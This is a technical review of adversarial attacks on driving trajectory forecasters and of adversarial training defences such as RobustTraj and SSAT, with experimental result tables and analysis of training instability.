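A diffusion forecaster starts from random noise and turns it into a path over a series of denoising steps. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, describe the training: the program adds noise to a recorded future, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the scene. The starting noise takes the place of the latent code. Since its distribution does not depend on the history, there is no history-dependent mean code for the deterministic attack to use. (The "adversarial" predictions in their title are sampled futures steered towards a collision with the car's plan. The history stays unaltered.)

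*TrajFlow* uses flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns a velocity that carries a noisy sample towards a plausible future. In both designs, the exact gradient has to pass through every step from the starting noise to the final path.

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) avoids computing gradients through the whole denoising chain when it attacks robots that choose their actions by diffusion. It alters the camera image to make the network mispredict the noise at individual steps. But as with the context attack, a larger error inside the model does not necessarily produce a more harmful output.

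*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DiffusionDrive, a driving planner that refines a set of candidate paths in two denoising steps and follows the highest-scoring one. Every attack could change each pixel of the front camera image by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| What the attack maximizes | Driving score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.91 | 1.0% |
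| Change in the encoded image | 0.92 | 1.0% |
| Model's loss | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| Denoising error | 0.60 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe features of the final path | 0.37 | 38.4% |

The attack on the final path did the most damage, and the attack on the encoded image did almost none, much as Cao and colleagues would predict. But the path attack also had an objective built to match the driving score, including terms for fast forward motion and for leaving the lane. Its gradients partly aligned with those of a separate collision loss, with average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50 on two drives. For the denoising attack, the similarities were close to zero. The path attack's advantage may therefore come from a better objective as well as from attacking the output.

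Results for robots that use flow matching are the opposite. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on the denoising process, made the robot model π₀ fail at nearly all the tasks it could otherwise complete. An attack on the output actions succeeded in 13.2% of cases, and one on the encoded image in 25.3%, even with a larger patch. The best point of attack may depend on the number of denoising steps and on whether the model chooses from a list of candidates at the end.

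All of these attacks change camera images, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on trajectory histories. *TrajRS* includes PGD attacks on MID, a diffusion forecaster for pedestrians, but only as a baseline for smoothed models. It does not explain how the gradients pass through the denoising steps. Outside driving, researchers have attacked the diffusion-based weather model GenCast. Nobody appears to have adversarially trained a diffusion or flow-matching trajectory forecaster, or to have attacked a flow-matching forecaster through its input histories. Cao and colleagues left normalizing flows, an older type of generative model, to future work.

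### Forecasters with a fixed set of futures

Many recent forecasters use a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, instead of a sampled code. They decode each query into one future and assign that future a confidence. This removes sampling noise from the gradients, but best-of-K error ignores the confidences. Suppose such a forecaster predicts one left turn and one right turn at the junction. An attack that lowers the confidence in left from 0.6 to 0.1 leaves the best-of-two error unchanged, but a planner that uses only the most likely future now prepares for the wrong turn.

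Bouzidi and colleagues offer a way to target this choice. Selecting the top candidate has no useful gradient, so their attack replaces the selection with a weighted average:

τ̂ = Σ_v w_v τ_v, with w = softmax(βℓ)

Here τ_v is candidate path v, ℓ holds the candidates' scores, and β, unrelated to the weight in a CVAE's loss, controls how much the average favours the highest-scoring candidate. If the scores are the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4, β = 1 gives a path that ends 2 metres to the left, between the two turns. With β = 10, the left turn gets 98% of the weight and the path ends 9.7 metres to the left. A larger β brings the average closer to the real choice, but its gradients shrink once one candidate scores clearly higher than the rest.

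Training can also leave a forecaster with fewer distinct futures than the number it outputs. *Mode-as-Sequence* notes that the usual method strongly trains only the predicted future closest to the recorded one, which often produces near-duplicates with similar confidences. A perturbation that moves one duplicate will probably move the others too.

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked Wayformer and AutoBot, which use learned queries, and ADAPT, which predicts a limited number of endpoints and paths. All three were trained on data from German roundabouts. The attacks perturbed acceleration and curvature, and constrained the altered future. The figures are best-of-six ADE in metres, and each attack was computed against the forecaster it was tested on.

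| Forecaster | No attack | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that AutoBot and Wayformer are very sensitive to small perturbations. But the two models' errors hardly changed when the allowed shift was quadrupled or when the attack was computed against a different model. AutoBot's error was also 14.48 metres under quarter-metre attacks computed against ADAPT. Searching for the perturbation that most harms one particular model would rarely produce such uniform results. The attack also smooths the recorded path, so the forecasters may be failing on some general feature of the processed histories rather than on the perturbations themselves. Running the same processing with no shift allowed (δ = 0) would separate these two explanations.

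### Joint forecasts of several road users

A joint forecaster predicts the whole scene at once, so that two cars do not both enter the same gap. Joint best-of-K error has to use the same sample k for every road user:

joint minADE_K = min over k of (1/N) Σ_i ADE( Ŷ_i⁽ᵏ⁾, Y_i )

The ordinary score can combine one car's path from sample 2 with another car's path from sample 5, even if the two cars would collide. *STEP* reports that ADAPT has an ordinary best-of-six ADE of 0.73 metres and a joint best-of-six ADE of 1.75 metres on unaltered Argoverse 2 scenes.

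Joint scores could also make attacks look more damaging. Suppose two cars at separate junctions both turn left, and the forecaster independently gives each left turn a probability of 0.6. A sample of the scene gets both cars right with probability 0.36, so the chance that five samples all fail is 0.64⁵, or 11%. If an attack lowers the first car's probability of turning left to 0.1, the chance that all five fail rises to 0.94⁵, or 73%. It would be 59% if only the first car were scored.

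*STEP* includes the joint forecasters ADAPT, AutoBot and FJMP, but reports only single-agent errors under attack. Schumann and colleagues could not attack FJMP directly because part of its preprocessing runs in software that does not compute gradients, so they tested it only on histories altered to mislead the other models. Li and colleagues' DTP-Attack needs no gradients and might work here if someone first defines what makes a set of joint futures wrong. Adversarial training has been applied to AgentFormer, which also predicts road users jointly. But no study appears to have used joint best-of-K error as the target of an attack, or to have tested whether adversarial training keeps the predicted paths consistent with one another.

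## Why training on attacked histories becomes unstable

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues report that naive adversarial training often becomes unstable when the forecaster learns from the harmful histories an attack has found. Several unrelated problems could be responsible. The attacker and the forecaster may keep adapting to each other without converging, as the two networks in a GAN can. The forecaster may overfit, either to one kind of attack or to the attacked training examples, and both failures are well known from classifiers. Or a forecaster that combines the history with a random latent code may stop using the history. The remedy depends on which of these problems the forecaster has.

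### Gradient steps that circle the solution

In a very small min-max problem, one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment:

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the next two points are (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2), each slightly further from the solution than the one before. Gidel, Berard and colleagues showed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². After 100 steps the distance has grown 1.64-fold, and a smaller step would slow the outward spiral but not stop it.

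GANs are prone to this because the generator and discriminator each take small steps against the other. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. Gidel and colleagues instead recommend extrapolation, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. In the example, this reduces the distance to about 61% of its starting value after 100 steps.

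Standard adversarial training instead holds θ fixed while it searches for a new δ for each batch, and it keeps δ inside a bounded set. In the small problem, suppose y must lie between −1 and 1. The best reply is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so the worst-case loss is |x|. Each gradient step then moves x by 0.1 towards zero. Starting from 1, x reaches zero in ten steps and stays within 0.1 of it afterwards. With simultaneous steps and the same limits on y, x would keep swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1.

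*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves a general version of this result, in which the search may miss the true maximum by up to e. After T steps, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed worst-case loss is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus 4ℓe, where ℓ is the maximum rate at which the gradient of the loss can change. A good search therefore prevents the circling, but more training does not remove the error left by a poor search. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU units do not have.

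*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) comes close to simultaneous play for classifiers by using a single gradient computation to update both θ and δ. The method repeats this update several times on each batch and carries the last δ over to the next batch. It still produced robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, so simultaneous steps are not necessarily harmful when δ stays within a small box.

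Circling is therefore an unlikely explanation for instability in AgentFormer, which has no discriminator. It is more plausible for Social GAN, whose generator and discriminator train against each other regardless of the attack on the history.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, and it withstood those attacks but failed completely against PGD. This is an example of catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under multi-step attacks usually drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under the one-step attack rises quickly.

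In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks, saving its weights every 100 batches to see how the drop happens. The table compares the last weights saved before the drop with the next ones saved.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
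| Cosine similarity of the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the one-step attack no longer points in a harmful direction. The network is then effectively training on clean images, which is why clean accuracy improves. Short attacks may miss the problem. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack with small steps, while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

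Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77%. The training loss therefore provides almost no gradient to move the collapsed weights back. To prevent collapse, Pan checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. This worked in every run of a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. It did not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, where the average drifts too.

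Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They argue that one-step perturbations come to contain a pattern that reveals the class, like the trigger in a backdoor attack, and that the network learns to rely on this pattern instead of the image. This resembles label leaking. One of their networks ended training with 76.62% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.00% under PGD. Fine-tuning on clean images helped only temporarily, but penalizing weights far from their layer's mean kept training stable.

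The two explanations may describe different stages. Pan found that the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged ones, so the network seems to collapse before it benefits from reading the pattern. Earlier fixes include random starting points, extra penalties in the loss and adaptive step sizes. Pan notes that the failure has returned in a new form after each fix.

One result hints at the same problem in trajectory forecasting. Cao and colleagues trained forecasters on PGD attacks with different numbers of steps, and only one-step training did worse. The others gave similar errors on both clean and attacked histories, so they used two steps. Two may be enough because a nuScenes history contains only a handful of positions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values. The worse result doesn't by itself show that the one-step forecaster overfitted catastrophically.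 If it had, its error would be low under one-step attacks and very high under longer ones.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. This usually starts when the program lowers the learning rate, a routine step late in training. Stronger attacks do not prevent it, and ordinary training rarely has this problem.

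Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tested this connection on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting began immediately after the learning rate was reduced, regardless of when that happened, and did not occur without a reduction. The researchers then tested later versions of the network on attacked training images that it had misclassified at epoch 60. Without the reduction, these versions classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly, but after it they classified most of them correctly. Smaller steps apparently let the network memorize individual perturbations, and what it memorizes is useless or harmful on new images. Lowering the learning rate less sharply and strengthening the attack both reduced the overfitting.

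Overfitting also varied with the attack strength ε, becoming more severe as ε increased to about 10, then less severe at larger values. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak attack leaves the model little to memorize, while a very strong one is too hard to memorize.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that late in training the network relies less on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and a label that gives "car" all the probability penalizes this. The network's robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined. Soft labels, which spread some probability over similar classes, preserve the shared features. The researchers cite an improvement from 41% to 48% in accuracy under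 attack on CIFAR-10.

According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), test images that lose robustness this way are usually still classified correctly when not attacked, so clean accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

It is unclear how much of this applies to forecasters. Cao and colleagues expected overfitting and generated more training drives partly to counter it. A recorded future resembles a label with all its probability on one class, so training on several plausible futures might help as soft labels do. But those futures would have to come from a model that is reliable on altered histories.

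### Forecasters that stop using the history

Cao and colleagues suspect another problem, which an ordinary classifier cannot have. The decoder receives the encoded history, C = f(X), along with the latent code Z. If attacks make C too unreliable, the decoder may learn to ignore it. The forecaster would then model p(Y | Z) instead of p(Y | X, Z), producing futures that look like driving but are unrelated to the car's recent motion.

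A CVAE makes this easier because its training codes contain information about the recorded future, so the decoder can reconstruct much of Y from Z alone. The Kullback–Leibler term discourages this but does not rule it out. *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes the opposite failure, in which conditional generators ignore the random code and return the same output for a given condition.

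#### The lemma

Cao and colleagues support their explanation with a lemma about the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ / ‖δ‖

The supremum (sup) is taken over all inputs and all nonzero changes. By the lemma, if nothing limits this constant during training, then for any history X and any number M, some network f and allowed perturbation δ give ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ ≥ M. For example, if the encoder is f(X) = wX with w = 200, a perturbation of δ = 0.5 moves the encoding by 100.

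This shows at most that magnification is possible, since f can be any network and may be one that training would never produce. The lemma also fails for some encoders, such as tanh(kX). Its Lipschitz constant, k, can grow without limit, but its output always lies between −1 and 1, so no perturbation can change the output by more than 2.

AgentFormer is a transformer, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. However, the constant is finite when inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, and the positions of cars around a junction are bounded.

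A large change in C may also be harmless. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by 1,000 and the decoder divides them by 1,000, the forecasts stay the same, even though an attack now moves the encoding 1,000 times as far. The history becomes uninformative only if attacks move its encoding further than real differences between histories do.

#### The MNIST test

The experimental evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Cao and colleagues trained a CVAE to complete each digit from the top-left quarter of its image. They trained one version on clean quarters, one on quarters with random black and white specks, and one on adversarially perturbed quarters.

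With clean training, the completed digit depended on the quarter the model received. After adversarial training, a given latent code produced the same digit whichever quarter the model received. A separate classifier with 99% accuracy scored ten completions for each of the 10,000 test images. Its average confidence that a completion showed the same digit as the original fell as the noise increased, and adversarial noise lowered it more than random specks did. Adversarial noise with ε = 0.1 was enough to make the model ignore the quarter.

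Assuming that brightness runs from 0 to 1, the quarter still contained the information at ε = 0.1, and the model failed to use it. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two would remove the perturbation. Ignoring the input could be the right response if specks covered most of the quarter and left little to learn from, but that does not explain the result at ε = 0.1.

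It is harder to tell whether forecasters behave in the same way. The corner of a digit is often ambiguous, so ignoring it adds little error. A car's history shows whether it is parked or travelling at 10 metres per second, and a forecaster that ignored this would make very large errors. In the half-metre experiments, naive adversarial training raised the clean ADE of mini-AgentFormer, the reduced model, from 2.05 to 2.75 metres. That is a substantial loss of accuracy, but it is small enough to suggest that the model still used most of the history. A direct test would be to give the forecaster a different car's history, keep the latent code fixed, and measure how far the forecast moves.

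### The RobustTraj algorithm

Cao and colleagues call their remedy RobustTraj. It adds two terms to the training loss, one to keep the encoding steady and one to keep the forecaster accurate on unaltered histories. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It draws histories X and their recorded futures Y.
2. With θ fixed, it runs two steps of PGD using the deterministic attack to find a perturbation δ for each history.
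3. It encodes both versions of each history, giving f(X) and f(X + δ).
4. It computes the training loss

   J(θ) = L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + β · ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

5. With δ fixed, it takes a gradient step on θ to lower J.

Here L is the forecaster's full original loss, which for a CVAE has the three terms given earlier. As with SegPGD, the attack maximizes a different loss from the training loss, so Danskin's theorem does not justify the last step.

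The clean term has precedents in image classification. Kurakin and colleagues replaced only some of the images in each batch with attacked ones and weighted their contribution to the loss. RobustTraj instead trains on both the clean and attacked versions of every history. Cao and colleagues expect the clean pairs to stabilize training because their distribution stays fixed.

The encoding term resembles the second term of TRADES, except that it compares encodings instead of outputs. Pan's one-step method also penalizes the squared difference between a classifier's scores for the clean and attacked images. This difference estimates how steeply the output changes in the direction of the attack. Pan found that the comparison has to start from the clean image. Starting from the attack's random initial point destroyed the network's robustness, because the penalty then flattened only the gradient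 that the attack used. RobustTraj avoids this problem by comparing with the clean history.

But an encoder can reduce the penalty from the encoding term by shrinking all its outputs, and the decoder can then enlarge them again. Unless another part of the model fixes the scale, a small penalty does not guarantee that the attack has become less disruptive. This is less of a problem for a classifier's scores, because their size determines the classifier's confidence and therefore its loss.

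#### What each term contributes

Cao and colleagues added the parts to mini-AgentFormer one at a time. They measured best-of-five ADE, in metres, for models trained and tested with perturbations of up to 1 metre.

| Training | Clean ADE | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Deterministic attack, encoding term | 2.31 | 4.28 |
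| Deterministic attack, encoding and clean terms | 2.19 | 3.83 |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from replacing the naive attack with the deterministic one, which accounts for 4.85 of the 5.37 metres by which the error under attack fell. The tests apparently used the deterministic attack too, which favours models trained on it. The two extra terms matter more on clean histories, where they account for 0.36 of the 0.59 metres by which the error fell relative to naive training.

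The clean term also lowered the error under attack by 0.45 metres. This is surprising because classifiers usually have to give up some robustness to gain clean accuracy. The result fits the idea that clean pairs anchor the model, but adding them also doubles the number of examples in each update, and Cao and colleagues did not test the clean term without the encoding term. The table contains only final errors, so it can't show whether training became more stable. That would require the errors during training or the spread of results over repeated runs.

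The choice of β raises further doubts about the encoding term. The next table shows results for different values of β with a half-metre bound, where β = 0 is the deterministic attack alone. Judging by the matching figures at β = 0.1, these models did not use the clean term.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ADE (m) | 2.61 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
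| ADE under attack (m) | 3.88 | 3.91 | 3.76 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.79 |

Cao and colleagues chose β = 0.1 as a good compromise. Yet the error under attack hardly depends on β, even when β grows a thousandfold. Clean error drops sharply when β goes from 0 to 0.01, then rises nearly to its original value as β increases further. Perhaps a very light penalty is enough to stabilize training, and a heavier one stops the encoder from distinguishing histories that really differ. But the results could also vary by a few tenths of a metre between runs, in which case much of the pattern would be noise.

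### Limiting the Lipschitz constant directly

The encoding term discourages magnification only for the perturbations that the attack finds. Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant to at most K would guarantee that ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖ for every perturbation δ, without a search.

Such a limit is usually imposed on each layer separately. A weight matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalization divides the matrix by this value, so the layer can no longer magnify anything. The bounds multiply across a chain of layers, so two layers that magnify by at most 2 and 3 magnify by at most 6 together. This product can be far above the true maximum, because the input that one layer magnifies most is rarely what the previous layer produces.

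*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can drop under the limit. A language model with 145 million parameters predicted 21.2% of text tokens correctly with its bound held below 10, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which guarantees nothing in practice. Even with so loose a bound, the constrained model's largest internal value on one batch of text was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

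A tight Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy less in small networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained a simple CIFAR-10 classifier with a bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% clean accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8 and kept more of that accuracy under attack. Mini-AgentFormer has only one transformer layer, so a bound tight enough to be useful might not reduce its accuracy much.

But a forecaster needs some sensitivity. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that a single global constant cannot suit every region of the input space, so imposing one can rule out the best solution. For example, a forecaster that repeats the last observed step magnifies opposite shifts of the last two observed positions 25-fold after 12 steps. A forecaster whose overall constant was limited to 10 therefore could not predict that every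 car would keep its current speed for six seconds. Limiting only the encoder would avoid this restriction, but the decoder could then magnify differences that the encoder had kept small.

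## How well adversarially trained trajectory forecasters perform

The first defences for trajectory forecasters did not use adversarial training. In their 2022 study of attacks, Zhang and colleagues rejected it because it takes too much computation and because a forecaster trained against one attack goal, such as a sideways error, may still be vulnerable to another. They tried smoothing and random changes to the training data instead. Researchers tested both objections in experiments from 2022 and 2023.

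### Smoothing and random changes to the training data

The attacks of Zhang and colleagues make a car's acceleration change unusually often, and smoothing the position history removes some of these changes. In the earlier example, a car travels at 10 metres per second and an attacker has shifted its last two positions by half a metre. A smoother could replace each position with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which would move the second-to-last position from −5.5 to −5.125 metres. A forecaster that extends the last step would then predict 68 metres after six seconds instead of 72.5, compared with a true figure of 60. Smoothing helps less with the latest position because there is no later one to average it with.

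Zhang and colleagues tested three combinations on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew the defence and computed gradients through it. The table shows the average changes in error.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on unaltered histories |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes in training, smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every history, in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only histories that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

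The second defence harms forecasts on unaltered histories so much because the forecaster was never trained on smoothed paths. In the false lane change described earlier, the training-time defence reduced the leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The self-driving car would then have braked at 6 metres per second squared instead of 12.

### RobustTraj on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues compared these defences with RobustTraj, using two attack steps in training and twenty in testing. The table shows AgentFormer's best-of-five ADE in metres. The third column gives results for an attack that could change each coordinate of the history by up to 1 metre. The last column gives results for Zhang and colleagues' attack, which also limits speed and acceleration.

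| Defence | Unaltered histories | Coordinate attack | Zhang's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Random changes and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Smoothing flagged histories | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

Naive adversarial training was a poor bargain here. Random changes with smoothing gave lower errors in all three columns, with no attack to compute during training. (With a half-metre bound, naive training did better under the coordinate attack, at 3.81 metres against 4.14.)

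Under Zhang's attack, naive training was worse than no defence. It made the forecaster less sensitive, as the attack added 0.96 metres to its error, compared with 1.48 metres for the ordinary model. But the naively trained model's error was already 0.70 metres higher before the attack, which outweighed that gain. The same thing happened in five of the six combinations of forecaster and bound that Cao and colleagues tested.

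RobustTraj reduced the error under the coordinate attack by 67% and raised the clean error by 5%. The better-known figure of 46%, from Cao and colleagues' summary, is for the half-metre bound, where the error fell from 5.09 to 2.73 metres. Social GAN's error under attack also fell, from 20.15 to 6.94 metres at the 1-metre bound, while its clean error rose from 4.80 to 5.07 metres.

Other measures also improved under the 1-metre attack. With the defence, the share of AgentFormer's predictions that left the road fell from 30% to 7%. The miss rate, which is the share of cases where even the best of the five predicted futures strays too far from the real path, fell from 88% to 51%, which is still high.

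RobustTraj's error under attack was almost the same with both bounds, 2.73 metres at half a metre and 2.86 at 1 metre, whereas the error after naive training rose from 3.81 to 6.81. RobustTraj's result is odd because doubling the bound doubles the error that an attack adds to a forecaster that extends the last step. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for each bound, and the 1-metre model may have learned to rely less on any single position. Alternatively, the attack may be failing to find the worst histories, since training and testing apparently both used the deterministic attack. The result under Zhang's attack is some evidence against this, but that attack is milder. A strong search that uses no gradients would be a better test.

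### Extra drives from a bicycle model

Cao and colleagues also trained RobustTraj on generated drives. For each road user in a scene, the program randomly picks forward, backward, left or right, then adjusts the acceleration and the change in curvature to shift the path in that direction. It computes the new positions with the kinematic bicycle model, which keeps the paths drivable.

The program minimizes

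(X − X_aug) · d + γ · (average of 1/(distance + 1) over the other road users)

where X is the recorded path, X_aug the generated one, d a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, and γ a weight. The first term falls as the path moves in direction d. The second discourages collisions: a road user 1 metre away contributes 0.5 to the average, and one 9 metres away contributes 0.1. A cap on the total shift keeps the car in its lane.

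In mini-AgentFormer, the reduced model, the generated drives lowered clean error from 2.19 to 2.11 metres at the 1-metre bound but hardly changed error under attack, which went from 3.83 to 3.82 metres. The drives therefore improve clean accuracy, and they can do so without adversarial training. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues added similar drives to AgentFormer's normal training, and its clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres.

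This makes RobustTraj's small increase in clean error look less impressive. The ordinary AgentFormer in the comparison, with an error of 1.86 metres, was apparently trained without generated drives. A model trained with them had an error of 1.69 metres. RobustTraj's error of 1.95 metres is about 15% higher than that, but only 5% higher than the ordinary AgentFormer's. The 1.69 and 1.95 figures come from different papers, so the 15% is only a rough estimate.

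### The planner test

To test whether better forecasts prevent accidents, Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples candidate paths along the road and repeatedly replans. They attacked several consecutive predictions with a 1-metre bound. The self-driving car collided with another vehicle in ten cases when it used the ordinary forecaster, and RobustTraj avoided all ten collisions. In one illustrated case, random changes and smoothing did not prevent the crash.

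With only ten cases, a forecaster that still caused a crash in a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of causing none. The cases also seem to be ones where the ordinary forecaster had failed, so the count would leave out any new collisions that RobustTraj caused elsewhere. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, as in *AdvDO*, and could not react.

### Describing the manoeuvre inside the forecaster

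SSAT, the semi-supervised method of Jiao and colleagues, tackles the second objection, that training against one attack goal may not protect against others. It gives the forecaster an explicit internal description of the manoeuvre. The first part of the network comes from LaneGCN, a forecaster that represents lanes and neighbouring vehicles as a graph. An encoder compresses its output into a latent space with three parts:

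- The headway is a single number, the time between the car in front and this car passing the same point.
- The lateral intention consists of three probabilities, for going straight, for turning or changing lane to the left, and for doing so to the right.
- The remainder is a set of normally distributed variables for everything else.

A decoder turns all three into a predicted path. Jiao and colleagues chose headway over speed because speed changes constantly, while a driver's headway is fairly stable and reflects the traffic ahead. They fitted a log-normal distribution to the headways in Argoverse 1, with a median of about 1.07 seconds, and the encoder has to produce values that follow it. Discriminators enforce this, as in a GAN. (They also give the design its name, adversarial autoencoder.)

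True labels exist for only some of the drives. A headway label requires a car in front, and an intention label requires a manoeuvre that stays clear for long enough. Where labels exist, training adds the loss

L_semi = −Σ g_lat log z_lat + (g_lon − z_lon)²

Here g_lat and g_lon are the intention and headway in the unaltered drive, and z_lat and z_lon are the encoder's estimates from the altered history. Suppose a car is going straight with a headway of 1.1 seconds. If the attack lowers the probability of "straight" to 0.2 and raises the headway estimate to 1.5 seconds, the loss is 1.61 + 0.16 = 1.77. For drives without labels, only the distributions constrain the encoder, which is why the method is called semi-supervised.

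During training, the program skips an attacked history if the forecast error stays below a threshold. If the attack changes the most likely intention, the program gives L_semi more weight. This pushes the forecaster to prioritise getting the manoeuvre right over predicting the exact path.

In one variant, Jiao and colleagues use MixUp to blend attacked scenarios with unaltered ones, aiming to recover some accuracy on unaltered ones. MixUp normally trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples.

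They trained each method separately against three attacks, with shifts of at most 1 metre. One attack maximized ADE, one pushed the forecast to the right, and one pushed it forward. The table shows results on Argoverse 1 in metres. The last three rows are averages over the three trainings. The second and third columns give the error in the direction of the attack.

| Method | ADE, ADE attack | Rightward attack | Forward attack | ADE, no attack |
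|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecaster | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 | 1.43 |
| Smoothing in training | 4.67 | 1.45 | 3.23 | 1.50 |
| Smoothing in use only | 4.32 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 1.68 |
| Random changes in training | 4.62 | 1.09 | 3.24 | 1.54 |
| Changes from a learned generator | 4.53 | 0.74 | 2.73 | 2.50 |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| SSAT | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
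| SSAT with MixUp | 3.73 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 1.64 |

Standard adversarial training beat smoothing and both kinds of augmentation under every attack, unlike in the RobustTraj experiments. One likely reason is that LaneGCN has no random latent code, whereas AgentFormer has one, and sampling it can interfere with the search for a harmful history.

SSAT's advantage over standard adversarial training is only 7% against ADE attacks but 28% against forward attacks. Its clean error is higher than that of standard adversarial training, and the table may understate how much SSAT raises it. Elsewhere, Jiao and colleagues give LaneGCN's clean ADE as 1.32 metres and note that adding the latent space reduces accuracy slightly. If the 1.43 metres in the table already includes that loss, SSAT raises clean error by 0.43 metres in total, or about a third.

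On Argoverse 2, SSAT reduced the ADE under attack from 4.52 to 2.67 metres but raised clean ADE by half, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres. On Apolloscape, it raised clean ADE by only 5%.

### Attacks that the forecaster has not trained on

The averages combine three trainings with very different results. The next table shows each training separately, again for Argoverse 1. Each cell gives the error in metres after standard adversarial training, then after SSAT.

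| Trained against | ADE attack | Rightward attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.17 / 5.16 | 1.58 / 1.66 | 3.59 / 3.78 |
| ADE attack | 3.76 / 3.24 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 2.66 / 1.45 |
| Rightward attack | 4.28 / 4.02 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 3.01 / 2.52 |
| Forward attack | 3.33 / 3.28 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 1.64 / 1.30 |

The worry about attack goals was justified for rightward training, which removed only 0.58 of the 3.59 metres of forward error. But forward training protected against every attack goal. With standard adversarial training, it even protected against ADE attacks better than training on ADE attacks did, leaving an error of 3.33 metres rather than 3.76. With SSAT, the two errors were nearly equal, at 3.28 metres for forward training and 3.24 for ADE training.

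If both attacks found the true worst case, training on the attack used in the test should work best. The ADE attack may be worse at finding it because it can push the forecast in any direction, so successive gradient steps may pull different ways, while a forward attack always pushes the same way. ADE attacks probably cause mostly forward and backward errors anyway, since forecasts shift more easily in those directions. Jiao and colleagues did not test these explanations.

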